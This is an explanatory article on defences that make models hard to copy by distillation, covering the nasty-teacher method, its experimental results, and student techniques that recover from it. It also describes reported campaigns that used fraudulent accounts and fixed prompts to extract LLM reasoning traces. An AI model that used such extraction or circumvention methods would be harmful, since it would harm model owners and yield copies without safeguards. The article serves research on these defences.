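# Undistillable teacher models: defences that make a model hard to copy by distillation

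## Distillation and how resistance to it is measured

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Engineers mostly use it to make large models cheaper to run. The student is usually smaller and faster than the teacher, and usually more accurate than if it had learned from ordinary training data alone. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gives the example of Gemini Flash, a family of models that Google distils from its larger Gemini models and offers as a quick, low-cost alternative. Distillation also works on somebody else's model. Even if a company keeps its model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training) private and only lets customers send inputs and receive answers, every answer can serve as a training example for a copy.

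An undistillable teacher gives answers that are good for ordinary users but poor training material for a student model. *Undistillable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with an image classifier called a nasty teacher, and other researchers have since applied it to language models. Whether such a defence works depends on how the student learns, what the copier has available, and which other student is used for comparison.

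### Learning from a classifier's probabilities

A classifier takes an input, say a photograph, and computes a raw score for every class it covers. These scores are the logits. To turn them into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the total. Distillation adds a temperature, $\tau$, which divides the logits $z_i$ beforehand:

$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

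Suppose a teacher, given a photograph of a cat, outputs logits of 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00004, which add little to the label "cat". At temperature 4 they become 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, which makes it easier to see that the teacher scores this cat as more like a dog than a truck. The true label treats dog and truck as equally wrong. A photograph of a cat on a truck would give different probabilities for dog and truck, and over thousands of pictures the student learns which things look alike and in which circumstances. Softened probabilities used in this way are called soft targets.

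Ma and colleagues give the student's training loss in its usual form, which goes back to work by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues in 2015:

$$L=\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}(\tau),\,p^{S}(\tau)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{S}(1)\big)$$

Here $p^T$ and $p^S$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities and $y$ is the true label. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, measures how far a distribution $q$ is from a distribution $p$, and it is zero when the two are equal. Suppose a student gives cat the teacher's 0.69 but splits the remainder evenly, with 0.155 each for dog and truck. The divergence is still about 0.06, so training keeps moving probability from truck to dog. The second term is the cross-entropy, the ordinary penalty for putting too little probability on the true label. The weight $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the student relies on the teacher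 versus the labels. The factor $\tau^2$ compensates for softening, which shrinks the first term's gradient by roughly the same factor.

Distillation improves the accuracy of classifiers by a fairly small amount. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Ma and colleagues trained a lightweight network, ShuffleNetV2, to 71.17% accuracy on labels alone and 74.24% with an ordinary teacher. A student can also outperform its teacher. When they trained a ResNet-18 network to learn from a trained copy of itself, the student scored 79.03% and the teacher 77.44%. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, ordinary teachers raised students' accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points.

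A copier can soften the outputs even when the logits are withheld. Ye, Hamidi and Yang (2025) point out in *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* that raising each released probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results to sum to one has exactly the same effect as dividing the logits by $\tau$. In the example, rescaling the fourth roots of 0.98, 0.02 and 0.00004 gives the same 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, apart from rounding.

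### Learning from text

A language model is also a kind of classifier. At every step it computes a logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software draws one token from the resulting probabilities and adds it to the text. Some services used to return those probabilities along with the text. Many have since restricted them because they help copiers, according to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), so a copier today often has only the text.

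The usual method is then fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. The copier collects prompts, records the teacher's response to each, and trains the student to predict every token of the response from the tokens before it. At each position the loss is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the student gave to the token the teacher produced. This loss is closely related to the classifier's loss. When the teacher draws its tokens from its own unmodified probabilities, the loss averaged over many draws equals the KL divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that the student cannot affect. Text is a noisy substitute for soft targets, but a copier can make up for the noise by collecting more responses.

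Reasoning traces greatly increase that volume. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working a language model writes before its final answer. If the answer to a sum is 18, the answer alone gives the student one or two tokens to learn from, while the trace may give several hundred, including every intermediate quantity and the order in which the teacher worked them out. The student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer, which is why Libon and colleagues call traces an especially rich training signal. One common way to copy a model, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), is to prompt it for worked solutions to hard scientific problems and store each prompt, answer and trace together as training data. The Forum, an industry body, adds that such requests can also be innocent, so they are hard to police.

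### Why owners want to prevent copying

Developers stand to lose an advantage that took a great deal of data, computing power and research to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, complained that rivals could acquire its models' abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost, and warned that copies were unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards against misuse. It accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The same month, the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini print its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. In a February memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused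 DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). The memo also alleged, in a passage printed by The News, that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation.

The reported numbers have since grown. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic attributed campaigns to seven laboratories based in China. It traced the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags, and Alibaba used the transcripts to help train its Qwen models. Also in September, three US security agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory (reported by MeriTalk), and OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses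 top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, disputes this account. Quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), he attributed the accusations to anxiety over technological hegemony and said that the whole industry uses distillation. SenseTime was later among the seven laboratories on Anthropic's list. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method; its complaint concerns permission and fraud. The number of exchanges also indicates how hard somebody tried to copy a model, not how much the student improved. On improvement, Anthropic says only that in its own research distillation gave significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

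### Where a defender can act

Defences that make a teacher undistillable change its answers, whereas rate limits, identity checks and account bans only restrict who gets them. Libon and colleagues list language-model defences that change answers by altering the weights, the choice of each token, or the finished text.

A defender can retrain the teacher so that all its outputs are poor training data for a student, as the nasty teacher method does. Another approach leaves the weights alone and biases sampling towards tokens expected to harm a student, usually with the help of a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the copier's unknown one. A defender can also have a second program rewrite the finished text, in particular the reasoning trace, before the user sees it. For classifiers, the choice is simpler, and the defender either retrains the network or perturbs its output probabilities.

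A defence built into the model's weights still protects the model when the owner ships it as a sealed program to run on customers' machines. Defences that change token choice or the finished text require the owner to keep control of the service, but the owner can then apply them only to some customers.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the owner plants in a model's outputs and can later look for in a suspect model or its text. A fingerprint is a set of characteristic responses that reveals which model a suspect was derived from. Either may help an owner prove in court that copying took place, but neither makes the student any worse. Ma and colleagues sought a different defence because existing ownership checks could detect a clone but not prevent one.

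### What counts as a failed student

Researchers report a defence's success as a drop in the student's accuracy, and the size of that drop depends on the baseline. One baseline is the accuracy of the same student taught by the same teacher without the defence. Another is the undistilled baseline, which is the accuracy the student reaches without a teacher. For a language model, that would be the student's accuracy before any fine-tuning on the teacher's text, or after fine-tuning on worked solutions the copier already had.

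The remaining yardstick needs more explanation. Label smoothing is a cheap trick for training a classifier without a teacher: mix the true label with a little uniform probability. With a mixing weight $\epsilon$ and a uniform distribution $u$ over the classes, the loss is

$$L_{LS}=(1-\epsilon)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p^S)+\epsilon\,\mathrm{CE}(u,p^S)$$

With three classes and label smoothing at $\epsilon = 0.1$, the target for any cat picture is 0.933 for cat and 0.033 each for dog and truck. Because dog and truck get the same probability, the target doesn't show which of them looks more like a cat. Smoothing still often raises accuracy a little because it discourages overconfidence, so some of the improvement credited to the teacher may come only from softer targets.

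Yang and Ye (2024) define a teacher as distillable with respect to a student if some distillation method makes that student more accurate than training it alone with label smoothing would. Ye and colleagues adopt this definition and give two reasons for comparing against label smoothing. First, as the temperature rises towards infinity, the soft targets flatten and distillation turns into label smoothing, so a copier with a useful teacher should do at least that well. Second, if the copier can't do better, the teacher is of no use to it, because label smoothing takes no extra effort and doesn't require anyone else's model.

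A set of invented figures shows how far the yardsticks can disagree about one defence:

| How the student learned | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the undefended teacher | 78% |
| From the defended teacher | 75% |
| Alone, with label smoothing | 73% |
| Alone, on true labels only (undistilled baseline) | 72% |

The defence works when compared with the undefended teacher, because it lowers the student's accuracy by three points, half of the six that distillation would have added. It fails against either of the other rows, since the copier still does better by querying the teacher. If the defended teacher's student had reached 72.5%, the defence would have passed the label-smoothing test but narrowly failed the undistilled one. The label-smoothing test is therefore easier to pass when smoothing helps the student. That seems reasonable, because the copier could have had the gain from smoothing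 without the teacher. But when margins are as thin as those on CIFAR-10, a few tenths of a point decide whether a defence passes.

Under this definition, a single method that beats the smoothed student proves a teacher distillable, but proving a teacher undistillable would require ruling out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. When researchers call a model undistillable, they can have shown only that distillation gave no gain with the students and methods they tried.

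### What the copier has to work with

Both teacherless baselines assume that the copier has labelled data. A copier with only unlabelled photographs cannot train on true labels or smooth them, so a student with 60% accuracy may still be useful to them, even if training on a labelled set would have given 72%. A copier who does have labels can also use them against the defence, either by lowering $\alpha$ to give more weight to the second term of the loss or by discarding the teacher's answers that contradict known labels.

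The inputs also matter. In the standard experiment, the student is trained on the same images as the teacher, which a real copier seldom has. Ma and colleagues also considered data-free distillation, in which the copier generates inputs, for example by adjusting random noise until the teacher's network responds to it as it would to a real picture. The original versions of this technique require computing through the teacher's network, which an ordinary commercial interface does not allow. Which of the losses above the copier can use depends on whether the interface returns full probabilities, a single label or plain text. Some services also let the customer write the opening words of the model's answer. Libon and colleagues treat such features, along with the number of queries and prompts available to the copier, as part of any claim about a defence.

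A claim that a model resists distillation should also state how much effort the copier made. A passive student trains on every output as released. Libon and colleagues found that nearly all evaluations of language-model defences had used a passive student, with a single query per prompt and no cleaning of the results. With an adaptive student, the copier responds to the defence by selecting, weighting, cleaning or re-requesting outputs. The laboratories in Anthropic's September account adapted in this way. One sent over twelve thousand test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then ran a larger campaign with the techniques that had worked.

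## The nasty teacher: training a classifier to give misleading probabilities

Ma and colleagues presented the nasty teacher at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations. They argued that existing defences against model stealing assumed a thief who labels synthetic or substitute pictures with the victim model's answers, and that none of them dealt with distillation. They compared their teacher to a backdoored network, which works normally until its input contains a secret trigger pattern. A nasty teacher also works normally, but any network trained to imitate it performs badly.

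Most users of a classifier want the top class, but a student model gains most from the probabilities of the other classes, because the label already gives it the top one. A defender using this method therefore tries to keep the top class right and scramble the other probabilities.

### Self-undermining distillation

The defender trains a classifier in the normal way and then freezes it, so that its weights no longer change. Next, the defender trains a second network of the same design on the same pictures. This second network becomes the nasty teacher, and the frozen one serves only as a reference during training. Ma and colleagues call the procedure self-undermining distillation, since the network learns to contradict a normal version of itself. Its loss is

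$$L_{N}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{N}(1)\big)-\omega\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{N}(\tau),\,p^{A}(\tau)\big)$$

where $p^N$ stands for the nasty teacher's probabilities, $p^A$ for those of the frozen network and $y$ for the true label. The cross-entropy works as in ordinary training and keeps the nasty teacher's answers correct. The KL divergence has a minus sign, so training increases it and pushes the softened probabilities away from the normal ones. The weight $\omega$ sets how strongly, and $\tau^2$ compensates for softening, as it does in ordinary distillation.

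For the photograph of a cat from the previous section, a normal teacher outputs logits of 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck. A nasty teacher might output 10, 0 and 9. The table compares these two teachers and a milder nasty teacher that outputs 10, 0 and 5.

| Teacher | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probabilities at temperature 1 | Probabilities at temperature 4 | KL divergence from normal at temperature 4 |
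|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10, 6, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 | 0.69, 0.25, 0.06 | 0 |
| Nasty | 10, 0, 9 | 0.73, 0.00, 0.27 | 0.54, 0.04, 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Mildly nasty | 10, 0, 5 | 0.99, 0.00, 0.01 | 0.73, 0.06, 0.21 | 0.23 |

All three teachers answer "cat", but a student of either nasty teacher learns that this cat looks much more like a truck than like a dog. In the second row, truck contributes 0.84 to the divergence, while cat and dog subtract 0.13 and 0.08. The loss therefore mostly rewards the nasty teacher for raising the probability of classes that the frozen network considered very unlikely. If the defender dropped the cross-entropy, the best output would put all the probability on truck, with a divergence of 2.87. The cross-entropy prevents this by penalising any loss of probability from the true class at temperature 1.

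The two terms conflict, and $\omega$ controls how far the nasty teacher departs from the normal one. With logits of 10, 0 and 9, the cross-entropy rises from 0.02 to 0.31 because the probability of cat drops from 0.98 to 0.73. If $\omega$ is 0.04, the KL term subtracts 0.04 × 16 × 0.63, or about 0.40. The total loss is then −0.09, below the normal teacher's 0.02, so training favours the nasty output. If $\omega$ is 0.004, the term subtracts only 0.04 and the normal output has the lower loss. The mildly nasty teacher has a lower loss than the normal one at either weight.

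That last case also shows why the loss uses a temperature. At temperature 1, the mildly nasty teacher looks harmless, and even gives the right answer a slightly higher probability than the normal teacher does. The false resemblance to a truck becomes prominent only when the copier softens the outputs to learn from them.

A defender can rearrange the probabilities of the wrong classes considerably with little loss of accuracy, because the top class in a real classifier usually leads by a wide margin. In *ADS-C*, a later defence for classifiers, Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) measured the total probability that ordinary trained networks give to the wrong classes at temperature 1. The median was below one in a million on CIFAR-10 and about 0.006 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the median gap between the two highest logits was 5.5, which makes the top class about 245 times as likely as the runner-up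 at temperature 1. At temperature 20, the setting Ma and colleagues used for CIFAR-100, the runner-up gets about three quarters of the top class's probability. A student that uses a high temperature will therefore learn the rearrangement in detail.

### What happened to the students

Ma and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The teachers were ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29, all standard image networks. The students included a plain five-layer convolutional network (CNN), the lightweight networks MobileNetV2 and ShuffleNetV2, and ResNet-18 itself. Each student trained on the teacher's training images with the usual distillation loss, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.9 on the teacher's outputs. The temperature was the same one the defender had used to make the teacher nasty, 4 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for the other two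 datasets.

With ResNet-18 as the teacher, the students reached these accuracies:

| Data | Student | Undistilled baseline | Normal teacher | Nasty teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain CNN | 86.64% | 87.75% | 82.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNetC-20 (a small ResNet) | 92.28% | 92.49% | 88.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.13% | 95.39% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | ShuffleNetV2 | 71.17% | 74.24% | 64.49% |
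| CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 69.12% | 73.11% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.44% | 79.03% | 74.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ShuffleNetV2 | 55.74% | 58.09% | 23.16% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 51.72% | 55.99% | 1.82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 58.73% | 61.45% | 44.73% |

Every student distilled from a nasty teacher in the standard way was less accurate than the same network trained on labels alone. The size of the drop varied widely. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 lost 2.63 points, while MobileNetV2 fell to 3.45% accuracy, where random guessing would give 1%. Even when the teacher and student were both ResNeXt-29 networks, the student scored 75.08% on CIFAR-100, 6.77 points lower than with labels alone.

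Ma and colleagues suggest that lightweight students suffer more because they depend more on the teacher's guidance. This can only be part of the reason, because ShuffleNetV2 and MobileNetV2 are both lightweight and have similar baselines, yet on CIFAR-100 one lost 7 points and the other 66. In *Distilling the Undistillable*, Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022) reran the experiments with the original code and added the plain CNN on CIFAR-100. It was the weakest of their three students there, scoring 58.38% without distillation, but the nasty teacher did not harm it. It scored 58.62% with the nasty teacher and 62.35% with a normal one. They had trained the CNN at temperature 4 and the other students at 20, which may explain the difference better than the CNN's size.

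Kundu, Sun and colleagues also reran the defence in *Analyzing the Confidentiality of Undistillable Teachers in Knowledge Distillation* (2021) and found the same general pattern. On CIFAR-100, a nasty ResNet-18 teacher lowered a MobileNetV2 student's accuracy from 69.24% to 7.13% and a ResNet-18 student's from 77.55% to 75.00%. The damage also carried over to the next copy, so a copier can't remove it just by distilling twice. A ResNet-18 distilled from a nasty ResNet-50 scored 72.47%, and a second ResNet-18 distilled from that student scored 70.99%, 6.56 points below its undistilled baseline.

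### What the teacher loses

*Undistillable* gives the accuracy gap between nasty and normal teachers as less than 1% in its introduction and at most about 2% in its results section. The largest drop in its tables is 2.60 points.

| Data | ResNet-18, normal to nasty | ResNet-50, normal to nasty | ResNeXt-29, normal to nasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.13% to 94.56% | not tested | not tested |
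| CIFAR-100 | 77.44% to 77.42% | 78.12% to 77.14% | 81.85% to 80.26% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 58.73% to 57.77% | 62.01% to 60.06% | 62.81% to 60.21% |

Three of the seven teachers lost more than one percentage point of accuracy. On both of the harder datasets, stronger teachers lost more, which is a drawback for a defence meant to protect expensive models.

Teachers that lost more accuracy weren't reliably better protected. On Tiny-ImageNet, the nasty ResNeXt-29 lost 2.60 points of accuracy and left a ResNet-18 student 4.20 points below its baseline. The nasty ResNet-18 lost only 0.96 points but left a ResNet-18 student 14.00 points below. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, ResNeXt-29 harmed students the most.

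Accuracy also doesn't capture everything users lose. Those who only want the top class will hardly notice the change, but those who rely on the probabilities, for instance to send doubtful cases to a human, may notice it more. In the worked example, the nasty teacher gives a 27% chance that the cat is a truck, while the normal teacher gives almost none. Ma and colleagues did not measure this loss. The owner also has to train two networks instead of one, although the finished teacher runs as fast as a normal one.

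### How the defender's settings change the result

Ma and colleagues tried values of $\omega$ up to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and up to 0.01 for CIFAR-100. A larger weight made the teacher more harmful to students but less accurate, so an owner can choose how much accuracy to give up for protection. A strict limit on accuracy loss may leave very little protection. In a later test of seven defences, Ye and colleagues chose $\omega$ so that each nasty teacher lost less than half a point of accuracy. Ordinary distillation at temperature 4 then gave students within about a point of the label-smoothing baseline. For example, a ResNet-18 student of a nasty ResNet-50 scored 78.41% on CIFAR-100, against 78.76% with label smoothing. The copier still gained nothing from distillation, but the catastrophic student failures seen in the original experiments had mostly disappeared.

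The value of the weight $\omega$ behind the published CIFAR-10 results is unclear. Ma and colleagues list it as 0.004 for CIFAR-10 in their main set-up, but as 0.04 in a later experiment at the same temperature. Both reruns used 0.04. With that value, Jandial and colleagues obtained 82.27% for the plain CNN, close to the original 82.46%, so 0.004 is probably a misprint. Anyone reproducing the work should check the value, because a tenfold difference is enough to change which outputs the training favours, as in the cat example.

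The defender can also choose a different architecture for the frozen reference network. Ma and colleagues replaced the frozen ResNet-18 with the plain CNN or ResNeXt-29, keeping ResNet-18 as the nasty teacher on CIFAR-10. ResNeXt-29 made almost no difference. With the CNN as the reference, the teacher's accuracy fell further, to 93.82%. They conclude that a weak reference network may make the nasty teacher less effective, and three of the four students lost less accuracy than with the ResNet-18 reference. The fourth, the plain CNN, lost 9.52 points instead of 4.18. The student that lost the most accuracy therefore had the same architecture as the reference network, but a single case does not establish that the match was the cause.

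### What a copier can change

A copier who does not know how the defender trained the teacher can still adjust the temperature used to train the student. Ma and colleagues tried temperatures from 1, which leaves the probabilities unsoftened, to 20. The nasty teacher lowered the student's accuracy at every temperature, and generally did more harm at higher ones.

The two reruns suggest that the student's temperature has a very large effect. Both trained MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 with a nasty ResNet-18 made at $\omega = 0.04$, and in both MobileNetV2 scored about 90% without distillation. Jandial and colleagues' student, trained at temperature 20, fell to 31.73%, while Kundu and colleagues' student, trained at temperature 4, scored 88.13%. Their training schedules also differed, so temperature may not account for the whole gap, but the direction agrees with the original experiment. Some of the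 largest drops in accuracy may therefore be due as much to the copier's settings as to the teacher.

The copier can also lower $\alpha$, which gives the true labels more weight. Ma and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1.0. Students did relatively better at small values, but still worse than they did without the nasty teacher. They point out that a small $\alpha$ also gives up most of the benefit of distillation, because a student that learns little from the teacher is close to one trained alone. This seems right for a copier facing a nasty teacher, as long as the copier uses the standard loss.

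The nasty teacher also harms students larger than itself. Ma and colleagues used ResNet-18 to teach the larger ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-29. On CIFAR-100, the normal teacher raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.12% to 79.94%, while the nasty one lowered it to 74.28%. ResNeXt-29 went from 81.85% to 82.14% with the normal teacher and to 78.88% with the nasty one. On CIFAR-10, the nasty teacher lowered accuracy by 1.85 points for ResNet-50 and 3.40 points for ResNeXt-29.

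All these students were passive, and their owners changed only the standard settings. Kundu and colleagues, Jandial and colleagues, and Yang and Ye (*Markov Knowledge Distillation*, 2024) later designed students that recover much or all of the lost accuracy.

### Copiers with less data

Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with between 10% and 90% of the training pictures, and students of the nasty teacher did worse than students of the normal one at every amount. This result is weaker than the earlier ones because it compares the nasty teacher's students with the normal teacher's, not with students trained without a teacher. A copier with a tenth of the data does poorly without a teacher and has more to gain from any teacher.

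They also tested copiers with no pictures at all, using a data-free method called DAFL. It trains a generator, a network that produces artificial pictures, until those pictures draw strong responses from the teacher, and then trains the student on them. With ResNet-34 as the teacher and ResNet-18 as the student, the results were:

| Data | Teacher, normal to nasty | Student, normal to nasty |
|---|---|---|
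| CIFAR-10 | 95.42% to 94.54% | 92.49% to 86.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.97% to 76.12% | 71.06% to 65.67% |

The students lost 6.34 and 5.39 points. Ma and colleagues argue that a loss of over 5 points would be unacceptable in a safety-critical use such as autonomous driving. But a classifier that is right 86% of the time would still be useful for many other purposes, particularly to a copier who started with no photographs.

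A second data-free method, DeepInversion, builds images from random noise. It produced recognisable images of the CIFAR-10 classes from the normal ResNet-34, but distorted noise and features of the wrong class from the nasty one. Ma and colleagues present this as a further benefit, because an owner may want to stop outsiders from reconstructing private training images. They support this with example images but do not measure how much private information either network reveals.

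A copier with suitable pictures but no labels falls between these cases. Jandial and colleagues trained students on a nasty teacher's probabilities alone and got 82.64% for the plain CNN on CIFAR-10 and 64.41% for ShuffleNetV2 on CIFAR-100. Both figures are slightly higher than the same students reached with labels at $\alpha = 0.9$, so the labels added almost nothing at that setting.

A copier without labelled data can also discard the probabilities and keep only the top class. The nasty ResNet-18 still classifies 94.56% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and self-undermining distillation is designed to preserve that accuracy. Ullah and Khojasteh note that a copier who reads only the top class gains nothing beyond what any equally accurate source of labels would provide. Those labels offer nothing new to someone who already has their own, but they may be most of what a copier wanted if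 the alternative is paying people to label thousands of pictures.

### Why misleading probabilities hurt a student

A nasty teacher can only harm students that imitate it imperfectly. A student that reproduced its probabilities perfectly would also reproduce its top class, so it would be just as accurate as the teacher.

Ma and colleagues base their explanation on the teachers' outputs. After softening, the normal ResNet-18 consistently gives one peak, at the right class, while the nasty ResNet-18 gives several. For one picture, it might respond strongly to both bird and dog. They think these false peaks mislead the student's training by misrepresenting which classes resemble each other. Jandial and colleagues describe the same pattern in more detail. A few wrong classes score almost as high as the right one, and the rest score close to zero. The student learns to treat the false peaks as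 nearly as important as the correct answer, and learns almost nothing about the classes with scores near zero.

The cat example suggests how this could lead to wrong answers. The normal teacher's logit for cat is 4 above its nearest rival, while the nasty teacher's is only 1 above. A student whose copy of the gap is off by 2 still answers "cat" if it learned from the normal teacher, but may answer "truck" if it learned from the nasty one. Small networks make larger errors, which fits the idea that weak students are harmed more, but does not explain why MobileNetV2 does so much worse than ShuffleNetV2.

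The amount of distortion also differs between datasets. Jandial and colleagues measured the KL divergence between a nasty ResNet-18 and its normal counterpart as 0.44 on CIFAR-10 and 14.6 on CIFAR-100. This is consistent with the much larger losses on CIFAR-100.

Ma and colleagues also examined where in the network the change happens. ResNet-18 converts each picture into 512 numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into one logit per class. The researchers plotted the features and the logits on two-dimensional maps that place similar pictures close together. The nasty teacher's features separated the ten CIFAR-10 classes much as the normal teacher's did, but its logits had shifted heavily. They concluded from the maps, without comparing the weights directly, that self-undermining distillation mainly changes the weights of the last layer. This would explain how the teacher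 stays accurate, since its features still distinguish the classes. It would also mean that anyone who obtained the weights could probably repair the teacher by retraining that layer, so the defence makes sense only while the weights stay secret.

The false-peak explanation was a hypothesis, and its lead author soon revised it. In *Sparse Logits Suffice to Fail Knowledge Distillation*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2022) wrote that it was still unclear why the distorted outputs were so damaging when the top label remained correct. They argued that the most important factor is sparsity, meaning that only a few classes receive any noticeable probability, whether or not those classes are misleading.

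## Students that learn from a nasty teacher anyway

If false peaks do the damage, a copier can correct them before training on them, or keep them away from the part of the student that gives the answers. Researchers published several such methods between 2021 and 2024, aimed at the original nasty teacher, which is trained to move its softened probabilities away from a normal network's while keeping the top class right. Nearly all the resulting students avoid most of the harm, but it is much less clear whether they gain anything from the teacher.

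### Skeptical students

Kundu and colleagues confined the teacher's influence to the student's early layers. A ResNet processes a picture in four blocks of layers, and a final classifier turns the result into logits. The researchers attached an extra classifier partway through a ResNet-18 student and used a nasty ResNet-50 to teach only that classifier, while the final one learned from the true labels. The earlier they attached the extra classifier, the less the teacher harmed the student. On CIFAR-100, the student scored 72.47% when the nasty teacher taught the final classifier and 77.19% when it taught one attached after the first block, compared with 77.55% without distillation. The same arrangement also reduced the benefit of a normal teacher, by up to 1.56 points.

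To make up for that lost help, they added self-distillation, in which a network learns from its own outputs. They call the result a skeptical student, and its loss has three parts with equal weight:

$$L=L_{\text{teacher}}+L_{\text{self}}+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p^{S}(1)\big)$$

The first part applies the ordinary distillation loss to a side classifier after the second block. The second part trains another side classifier, after the third block, on a mixture of the labels and the softened outputs of the student's own final classifier. The last part trains the final classifier on the labels alone. The copier can remove both side classifiers after training, so the finished student is no larger than usual.

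| Data | Teacher and student | Undistilled baseline | Ordinary student, nasty teacher | Skeptical student, nasty teacher | Ordinary student, normal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 90.12% | 88.76% | 91.02% | 91.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 77.55% | 72.28% | 77.25% | 79.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-50 | 78.04% | 74.14% | 78.65% | 79.56% |
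| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 | 69.24% | 7.72% | 66.38% | 75.28% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-18 | 63.07% | 53.60% | 65.76% | 67.35% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 | 57.01% | 4.81% | 54.74% | 64.99% |

The largest improvements in the table are the least useful to a copier. On CIFAR-100, a skeptical MobileNetV2 student scores almost 59 points higher than an ordinary one, but still 2.86 points lower than one trained without the teacher. Kundu and colleagues tested twelve combinations of data, teacher and student. The skeptical student beat the ordinary one in all twelve, but it beat the undistilled baseline in only six, once by 0.01 points.

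Even those six successes may not be due to the teacher. Self-distillation can raise accuracy without an outside model, and Kundu and colleagues report no student trained with self-distillation alone. Their ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet beat its baseline by 2.69 points, but without that control, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the nasty teacher's outputs. They also did not compare their students with students trained using label smoothing.

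Their maps of the student's outputs on CIFAR-10 support the idea that the damage stays in the side classifier. The side classifier that learned from the nasty ResNet-50 had the same kind of shifted clusters as the teacher, while the final classifier's clusters looked like a normal teacher's.

A copier may not know whether a teacher is nasty. With a normal ResNet-50 teacher on CIFAR-100, a skeptical MobileNetV2 scored 71.76%, compared with 75.28% for the ordinary student. Combining the outputs of its final and side classifiers raised its accuracy to 76.32%. With the nasty teacher, the same combination lowered accuracy from 66.38% to 62.93%, because it included the classifier that the teacher's outputs had damaged. A copier with some labelled test pictures could try both versions and keep the better one.

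### Whether the harm passes to the next copy

A skeptical student, unlike an ordinary one, does not pass the harm from a nasty teacher on to the next student. Kundu and colleagues trained a skeptical ResNet-18 from the nasty ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, then used it to teach an ordinary ResNet-18. The skeptical student scored 77.43%, and the ordinary student it taught scored 79.22%, 1.67 points above the baseline.

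A ResNet-18 student gains about as much from a normal ResNet-18 teacher as from the nasty one. In the same set of experiments, a normal ResNet-18 trained on labels raised another ResNet-18 to 78.96% accuracy. The copier could therefore have got most or all of the improvement without querying the protected model.

### Flattening the false peaks

Jandial and colleagues left the student's architecture alone and changed what it learned from. The first of their two methods, High-Temperature Composition (HTC), softens the teacher's outputs with a temperature of around 50 or more and then mixes in the true label:

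$$y_{\text{HTC}}=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,p^{N}(\tau)$$

For the photograph of a cat, the nasty teacher's logits were 10 for cat, 0 for dog and 9 for truck. The table compares plain label smoothing with the targets a student could derive from these logits.

| Training target | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasty teacher at temperature 4 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Nasty teacher at temperature 50 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
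| The same, mixed with the label at $\alpha=0.9$ (HTC) | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Label smoothing at $\epsilon=0.9$ | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Truck gets about nine times the probability of dog at temperature 4, but only 1.2 times at temperature 50. At the higher temperature, the label restores a clear lead for cat.

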